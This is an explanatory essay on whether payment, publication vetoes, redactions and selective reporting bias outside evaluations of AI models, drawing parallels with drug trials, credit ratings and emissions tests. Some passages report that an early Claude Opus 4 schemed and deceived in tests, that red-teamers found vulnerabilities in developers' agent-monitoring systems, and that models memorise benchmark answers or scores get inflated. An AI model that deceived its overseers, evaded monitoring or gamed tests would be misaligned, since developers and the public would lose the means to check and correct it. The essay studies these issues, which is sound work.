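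A follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), covered 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and the companies published all of those accurately. Of the other 15, seven were published with their disappointing results plainly stated, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint article that reported a success. That article pooled the two failed trials, both of desvenlafaxine, and got a statistically significant result using a different method from the planned one for patients who dropped out. When Turner's team pooled the same trials using the planned method, the result was not statistically significant.

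The share of unsuccessful trials that companies reported accurately rose from 11 to 47 per cent. The average inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and most of what remained came from one drug, vilazodone, whose advantage over placebo was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals. None of vilazodone's five unsuccessful trials was published. The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The two newest drugs showed no sign of selective reporting. New rules on registering trials probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have too, and four drugs are too few to separate the causes.

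### Contracts that let sponsors block publication

Doctors who run a company's trial could publish a bad result themselves, unless they have agreed not to. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) covers 44 protocols that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995, and another 44 from 2004. Forty of the older protocols and 41 of the newer ones restricted the investigators' freedom to publish. In half of the trials, the sponsor could have prevented publication.

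Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada for clinical trials with some industry involvement. Of the 456 that mentioned an agreement on publication, 393 (86 per cent) gave the company the right to reject manuscripts, or at least to review them. The wording was often too ambiguous to tell these two rights apart, so the researchers counted them together. This means that at most 86 per cent of the 456 protocols themselves gave the company a veto.

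Few readers of the resulting articles could have known about the terms. Of the articles reporting 268 trials with a known agreement, 197 did not mention it. Another 25 implied that the investigators were free to publish, but in 18 of those cases the protocol restricted them.

*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) found much the same in Danish trials from 2012 and 2013. Protocols or related documents restricted publication in 29 of 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, but in only one of ten that they partly sponsored. Across all 42 trials, the sponsor could delay publication in 21, and in 13 the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. None of the consent forms told patients about any restriction on publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements before they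 could read the documents.

These studies show how often sponsors had such powers, but not how often they used them. In the sample that Kasenda and colleagues studied, 60 per cent of company-sponsored trials reached a journal, the same share as trials that academics sponsored with some company help. That sample therefore gives no sign that the clauses reduced the number of trials published, although they could have changed what the articles reported. An investigator who knows that the sponsor can reject a manuscript may soften it before anyone objects.

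### What AI evaluators agree to

OpenAI's contracts have included a similar veto. The excerpts it released in November 2025 allow an assessor to use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial and reveals no confidential information without permission. The assessor must also submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it.

The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the assessor produces by using them. A model stops being confidential when the public gets access to it, but versions that OpenAI never releases stay confidential, and those may be the most informative ones for a safety test. For example, the fault that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra appeared only in versions without the usual filters. SecureBio published that result, but under a contract with this wording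 it would have needed OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI said it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the excerpts do not limit its veto to those grounds. Nothing in them would give an assessor the right to publish a finding that OpenAI blocked because it was embarrassing. The company pointed to reports published by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular after OpenAI's review. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has blocked a report for being unfavourable, but outsiders would find it hard to notice if it had.

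Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had described the same division in answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Evaluators could publish tests they ran independently on a released model, but they needed approval to publish results from before the release. The veto therefore covered the findings that matter most when a developer decides whether to release a model.

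The embedded programmes of autumn 2026 have better terms. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

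Under a much stricter term, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. If they found that such a model deceived its users, they could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face showed that a model can do harm before its release. Outsiders cannot test internal models themselves, so this restriction withholds results that the public can't get anywhere else.

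Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask the firm to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can tell readers so. It calls the right to discuss such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

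METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive material, but METR can disclose whether Anthropic did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

| Arrangement | Who controls publication | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Developer's stated reasons |
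|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | OpenAI must approve in writing | Anything, on the wording of the clause | The excerpts grant no such right | Confidentiality, intellectual property, factual accuracy |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Transluce | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions; which access requests OpenAI refused | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
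| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo Research | Confidential information; unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions affect its conclusions; refusals to confirm statements | Confidentiality |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR | Sensitive non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | Misuse by malicious actors; commercial sensitivity |

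AI developers have security reasons for withholding test results that are stronger than any reason a drug company could give for hiding a failed trial. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for keeping safety evidence from the public, although the examples Anthropic gives, information about computing and training, could help a less careful rival catch up. Both reasons justify removing details but not hiding an evaluator's unfavourable conclusion, so a power to redact is easier to defend than a veto over publication.

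### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic, for example, had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It made extensive redactions, which it said were to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to accept METR's judgement on questions where another expert might have disagreed.

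On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed what Anthropic had told the public about these risks in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version of a report by Anthropic differed from a private version. METR read both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators,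 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Readers know this because METR could see the private version and was allowed to discuss how the two differed. A right to publish conclusions is therefore very useful even when most of the evidence has to stay secret.

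METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model and had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence anyway. It agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

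The extent of redaction has varied. METR reported that, apart from the redactions it noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions from the risk assessment it carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR (2026) went further in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. It could do this because Anthropic had shown it the unredacted report.

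Evaluators could make such disclosures more useful by stating how much of the missing evidence was reassuring and how much was alarming. If a developer removes ten pieces of evidence to protect trade secrets, one would expect some of each. If nine of the ten were alarming, readers would have reason to suspect that the developer removed some of them to avoid embarrassment. An evaluator could publish that count without revealing any of the secrets.

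### Summaries in system cards

The public may learn about an evaluator's findings from the developer's system card without reading the evaluator's own report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it sometimes publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator and sometimes writes its own summary. It shows evaluators the summary before publication but has the final say on what goes into the card.

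A summary can mislead by omission. Suppose an evaluator reports that it found no dangerous behaviour in a week of testing, that it expected to find more with better tools, and that it could not test the final version. A system card that included only the first point would be accurate but far too reassuring. Publishing the evaluator's report alongside the card, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra, lets readers check the summary.

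A test that a developer leaves out entirely is harder to notice. If a company commissions six outside tests and cites only the four most favourable, readers of the system card have no reason to suspect that the other two exist. The evaluators who ran those two may need the company's permission to speak, and outsiders may not know whom to ask. In the same questionnaire, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said that it used outside evaluators but preferred not to name them.

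### Choosing the best of 27

The best-documented case of AI developers choosing which test results to publish involves a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores, which developers cite in their advertising. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers had privately tested many unreleased variants of their models there and chosen which to make public. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models.

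A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can gain from luck alone. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance differences in the votes give each score a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each score has about a 97.4 per cent chance of being less than 1.95 standard errors too high. The chance that this is true of all 27 scores is 0.974²⁷, or about one half, so the highest score has about an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard errors too high. On average, it is 2.0 standard errors, or 10 points, too high.

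| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a limit of ten would still allow an average error of 1.5 standard errors. Singh's team also tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies' scores differed by 17 points, and four other models ranked between them.

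Meta's variants were probably not equally good, and releasing the best of several versions is ordinary product development. The calculation shows only how much of a winning score could be luck. Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard, so they had a conflict of interest too.

LMArena replied that it had been open about pre-release testing since March 2024 and that any developer could submit more models. It argued that if one company chose to run more tests than another, the second had not been treated unfairly. It rejected the proposal to publish the scores of unreleased variants because nobody outside the developer could use those models. However, it accepted a recommendation to show models to voters more evenly and said it would design a new sampling method. Earlier that month, it had promised to tighten its rules after Meta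 advertised the score of a Llama 4 variant that was tuned to please voters and was not the version Meta released.

LMArena's reply about fairness between companies does not address the statistical problem, because a score can be too high even if every developer has the same opportunity to inflate it. New votes reduce the error. If a variant starts 10 points too high and then receives as many new votes as it had before, its combined score will be about 5 points too high on average. A score based only on the new votes would not have this error.

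A developer that wants reassurance from a safety test will look for the lowest score. Suppose it trains 27 versions of a model, each of which an attacker can defeat in 2 per cent of attempts, and tests every version 1,000 times. The lowest measured attack success rate will typically be about 1.1 or 1.2 per cent. The developer could release that version and publish its score in good faith, without realising that the version was no safer than the others. An outside evaluator could correct the error by retesting the chosen version, as long as the developer published the new result whatever it was.

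### A regulator with the full file

Researchers know that selective publication inflated the average effect size of antidepressants from 0.31 to 0.41 because the FDA had the complete trial results. No government agency has equivalent records for AI models. Bodies such as UK AISI have the results of their own tests, but not of every test that a developer ran or commissioned, so nobody can make the same calculation for AI.

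The closest equivalent in the 2026 agreements is the unredacted report that Transluce will give to the OpenAI Foundation's committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the foundation's board. It will receive only one evaluator's findings from a six-week pilot, whereas the FDA can compare all the late-stage trials of a drug.

An AI regulator that received the full test results would also need the power to release at least a summary of them. The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials for years, while doctors saw only what the journals published. Turner's team could correct the record only because the agency makes its reviews of approved drugs public.

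Developers might object that a central file of dangerous findings would attract spies, and that leaks could help attackers and competitors. Those are good reasons to keep sensitive details out of the file. The comparison with the journals relied mainly on each drug trial's planned primary outcome and result, and did not depend on patients' records or the drugs' recipes. A similar file for AI could list each test, the version of the model, the planned measure and the score, while the evaluator kept the dangerous prompts and answers.

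## Does wanting to be invited back bias an evaluator?

An evaluator that is free to publish its findings may still soften them if it hopes to work with the developer again. Even if its fee for the current job is safe, a harsh report may lead the developer to hire someone else next time.

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from a developer. The developer decides each year whether to renew the contract, and never returns once it has left. If the chance of renewal is 90 per cent each year, the firm can expect to earn 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵, or about $3.7 million, over the next five years. If a harsh report lowers the yearly chance to 60 per cent, the expected total falls to about $1.4 million. The report then costs the firm about $2.3 million in expected income, even if nobody has offered to pay for a more favourable one.

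The expected loss is smaller, about $1.2 million, if the developer soon forgives the firm and the chance of renewal drops to 60 per cent only the first time, then returns to 90. The firm also saves the cost of the work it no longer does, but that helps little if it is small and would have to lay off staff.

These percentages are invented, because developers do not publish how often they rehire evaluators after harsh reports. Better evidence comes from bond ratings and vehicle emissions tests, where the inspector also depends for business on the party it inspects.

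### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Companies that issue bonds want high ratings, which let them borrow more cheaply, while investors generally want accurate ones. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tests the effect of payment by comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A stronger economy can't explain the change, since it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

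Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. That saved issuers about a tenth of a percentage point in interest. S&P raised its ratings only where it could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker. It may have been too strict before 1974, but if it had only been correcting that, it would probably have raised other ratings too.

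*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with their rating agency longer had higher ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. The higher ratings may not reflect favouritism, since a company can learn over the years how to present itself to a particular agency. An AI developer that works repeatedly with one evaluator could likewise learn which tests to prepare for.

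*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of Fitch as a third rating agency alongside Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, though growth varied by industry. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for differences between companies.

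Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with high ratings when Fitch's market share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large. Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that agencies protect their reputations to earn future profits, so when competition reduces those profits, agencies have less to gain from being accurate.

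However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government bonds, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators also weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The evidence that issuers' fees raised ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition did.

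### Garages with rivals nearby

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and when they didn't return, the garage could also lose repair work worth far more than the test.

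Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. This is a small increase, but only 7 per cent of cars failed, and Bennett and colleagues estimated that one more competitor led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Garages may differ between crowded and quiet areas for other reasons, so the researchers looked at cases where competition should matter less. The 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages, or for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to cheat. It had the most effect on garages in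 their first year, 40 per cent of which closed within that year.

Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observing it, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these patterns. The leniency persisted even though state officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 garages' licences.

Competition can also discourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises research in which companies did significantly worse in the market after misconduct only if they faced competitive pressure. This may be because customers often dislike misconduct and, where there is competition, can go elsewhere. In car emissions testing, however, a driver whose polluting car passes has no reason to switch garages, and the people who breathe the exhaust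 are not the garage's customers.

Unlike the driver, an AI developer also wants to know about real faults. But it can get both an honest test and a flattering report if the evaluator describes the faults in private and plays them down in public. The pressure should therefore mainly affect what an evaluator publishes. It may also be stronger than in the car market, since a garage has thousands of potential customers, while only a handful of companies build frontier models.

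These studies show that inspectors can become more lenient without anyone bribing them. However, none of the studies assigned inspectors at random, unlike an experiment economists ran with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Evaluators that take no fee

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs developers to invite it to test unreleased models. That access lets it produce reports that nobody else can, which help it attract donors and staff. Access therefore benefits the evaluator much as a fee would, and a developer can usually withdraw it without giving a reason. Free use of models is also worth money, and Gyges argues that an evaluator isn't financially independent if it refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars.

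Yet some evaluators have criticised developers and still been given access afterwards. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In May it criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's risk report, and that October Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused too few dangerous requests.

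These cases suggest that a harsh finding doesn't always end the relationship. But METR is among the best-known evaluators, and Dario Amodei had named it as an example when he promised to admit outsiders, so dropping it would have been embarrassing. A developer could stop inviting a less famous firm without anyone noticing. Published criticism also can't show what an evaluator decided to leave out.

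### Donors and future employers

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Under the letter's terms, this means at a minimum that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward depends on the findings.

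In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members, twelve research organisations, fall short of real independence. Bak-Coleman traced their funding and staff and described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. People move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety.

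Bak-Coleman considers an evaluator independent if a reasonable outsider would think it free from undue influence, and METR's own conflict policy contains a similar test. To show how the arrangement might look from outside, Bak-Coleman imagines oil companies' backers funding a charity that funds the companies' environmental inspectors. Few people would call those inspectors independent just because the money came through a charity.

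People involved in the Forum replied by citing AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objected that the standard has gaps and can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. The standard covers, for instance, whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer, but not whether they are about to. One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed the talks.

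Developers and evaluators want to hire the same people. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR has to compete with frontier labs for staff. An evaluator's employees may therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that could later hire them, even if their employer takes none of the developer's money.

METR refuses both developers' fees and donations from frontier developers' employees, while Transluce accepts such donations. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the field has always been small and that former developer employees are well suited to judging models (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Curi also reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended.

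Someone who has never trained a large model may not know which questions to ask, and it would take years to build a field of experts with no ties to the industry. But expertise does not remove a conflict of interest, and an evaluator could at least keep people who are in job talks with a developer from working on reports about that developer.

Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but not that they have changed any findings. It is also unclear which way they would bias a finding. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, but the same donor may donate because they fear what AI could do.

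### The pull towards alarm

Some evaluators may gain from making models look more dangerous than they are. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening findings do well in the press and on social media, which encourages evaluators to choose tests that might produce them. A headline saying that a model can deceive people draws almost as much attention if the model did so in 1 per cent of tests as in 50 per cent.

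Leicht also points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. Alarming results help those campaigns, and successful campaigns would bring the evaluators more work. These arguments are about incentives and don't measure bias, but the same is true of much of the case against evaluators that depend on developers.

Some funders already have strong views about the risks being evaluated. Critics have singled out METR staff and other evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. A donor who thinks AI could destroy humanity may be more inclined to support an evaluator whose reports agree. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a similar bias in an experiment on credit ratings, where participants' ratings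 leaned towards the position of the investor who was their client. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. Replacing developers' fees with donations may therefore reverse an evaluator's bias without removing it.

Alarming results can also benefit developers. Leicht notes that evidence of a worrying ability is also evidence of a powerful product, which helps a company that wants to look close to human-level AI. The benefit is limited because a model that crosses a danger threshold needs costly safeguards. But developers can't promote themselves with findings that their safeguards are weak or their managers careless.

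The two incentives therefore may not cancel out. An evaluator that wants to please both its donors and a developer could exaggerate what AI models can do while being lenient about how that developer controls them. This is only a prediction from the incentives, and the November review of Anthropic's risk report doesn't fit it well. In that review, METR accepted that the risk was low but challenged the company over its warning threshold.

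### When reputation is enough

A developer gains little from citing an evaluator that nobody trusts, so evaluators have a commercial reason to be accurate. Credit rating agencies used to make the same argument. In 2007, according to a stock analyst whom Becker and Milbourn quote, S&P claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues". How well this incentive works depends on how much a firm would lose if someone exposed a lenient report, and how likely that is.

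The firm in the earlier example loses an expected $2.3 million by being harsh. Suppose it could avoid that loss by softening its report, but would lose all its clients at once if anyone found out. If the developer is its only client, softening pays unless the chance of exposure is above about 62 per cent. That threshold falls to about 16 per cent with four equally valuable clients, and to about 6 per cent with ten. Reputation is therefore a stronger restraint on a firm with many clients, but AI evaluators have few potential clients.

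An evaluator's mistakes may also be unlikely to be exposed. Becker and Milbourn point out that defaults are rare and can come years after a rating, so a rating agency's mistakes are slow to appear. Catastrophes caused by AI should be rarer still. If an evaluator puts the chance of a serious incident at 1 per cent a year when it is really 3 per cent, there is still a 74 per cent chance that ten years will pass without an incident and the evaluator will appear to have been right. Even if an incident occurs, the evaluator can fairly say that it never ruled one out.

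Outsiders can check some claims within days. If an evaluator calls a model's safeguards robust and hobbyists defeat them on the day of release, the error will be public. Concern for reputation should therefore deter biased findings better in tests of public safeguards than in estimates of catastrophic risk or reports on internal models, where the developer may also have redacted the evidence.

Having several evaluators test the same model can also expose a lenient report. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to give more than one organisation access and let the organisations explain where their conclusions differ. But having more evaluators to choose from could make matters worse if each developer hires only the most lenient. Corporate borrowers have less scope to choose lenient raters, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued corporate bonds in the United States, even when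 the issuer refuses to pay. AI evaluators can also test public models without the developer paying them, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, but they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access.

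## Is there direct evidence that payment has biased AI test results?

No published study appears to have compared the results of AI tests that developers paid for with those of unpaid or government tests. AI testing therefore has no figure comparable to the risk ratio of 1.27 that Lundh's team found for drug trials.

None of the closest studies measures whether payment biased results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced where evaluators' money came from but not what they concluded. Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at how developers and outsiders cover matters such as fairness, privacy and environmental costs, so they sorted evaluations by who ran them, regardless of who paid. *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed that developers can gain by choosing which scores to publish, which they can do without paying the tester.

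There is much better evidence of conflicts of interest than of biased results. Bak-Coleman, for example, mapped ties between funders, developers and evaluators. To demonstrate bias, researchers would have to show that results change when the payer does, as S&P's ratings did after 1974. Bak-Coleman argues that public trust in evaluators' independence matters as well as actual influence. On that view, a serious conflict is a problem even if it never changes a result. That is a reasonable argument for stricter rules, but readers can't use it to decide how far to discount a particular score.

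### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over developer funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them.

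Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI then added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

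Those facts came out in January 2025, after a post on the web forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and been told not to discuss them by email. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's funding and access, and that it should have negotiated harder. But the contract did let Epoch AI tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI had told some of them, without naming the company.

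OpenAI could see FrontierMath's problems and solutions, except for a reserved set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. In January, Epoch AI was still preparing the reserved set. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on those problems.

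A developer that has the answers to a test can train a model on them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) mentions a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older ones. OpenAI had promised not to train on FrontierMath, but only verbally.

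Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a developer could keep this promise and still benefit. It could test many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score. Some of those changes would make the model better at mathematics in general, while others would help only with these problems.

The 50 reserved problems could reveal a greatly inflated score but not a slightly inflated one. Suppose a model solves 25 per cent of the 250 problems that OpenAI had seen in full. If the two sets are equally hard, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the scores. Only a score below about 12 per cent on the reserved problems would be strong evidence that the 25 per cent score was inflated.

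Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The lower score does not prove that access to the answers had inflated OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

FrontierMath therefore provides clear evidence of a concealed conflict but not of a biased result. It also differs from most of the cases that worry critics of paid safety testing, because OpenAI ran the December test itself, leaving Epoch AI no findings to tone down, and developers want to advertise high mathematics scores. The episode does show that public records can omit a funder when a contract forbids disclosure. For several weeks in late 2024, researchers relying on public documents would not have known that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

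Epoch AI promised afterwards to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish both. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems, with better disclosure. Epoch AI now has other large sources of money. It says the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 to improve FrontierMath in March 2025 and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. One LessWrong commenter had estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to create.

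### Evaluators that published bad news

Evaluators have also reported findings unfavorable to developers. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's assessment of an early version of the model. That version schemed and deceived so often in tests that Apollo Research advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic said the version had a bug that it had since fixed.

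In a more recent example, METR reviewed Anthropic's August claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 20 October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

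Anthropic had the right to veto this critical review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, but its conclusions stayed the same. However, the review still supported Anthropic's main claim. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. A review that called the risk high would be a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to allow criticism.

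Two days later, METR published an account of weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misbehaviour. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities.

| Evaluator | Unfavourable finding | Did the developer pay a fee? |
|---|---|---|
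| Apollo Research, May 2025 | An early Claude Opus 4 was too deceptive to release | Unconfirmed |
| METR, March 2026 | New vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents | No |
| METR, May 2026 | Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion | No |
| SecureBio, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts | Unconfirmed; SecureBio asks for funding in some engagements |
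| METR, October 2026 | Anthropic's August risk report could not confidently rule out misalignment | No |
| METR and Redwood Research, October 2026 | New vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring | METR: no. Redwood Research: unconfirmed |

Most of the examples come from METR, which takes no fees for evaluations, so they are not evidence of how a fee affects results. That evidence would have to come from harsh reports by evaluators known to have been paid for that particular job, but developers and evaluators seldom disclose payment in that much detail.

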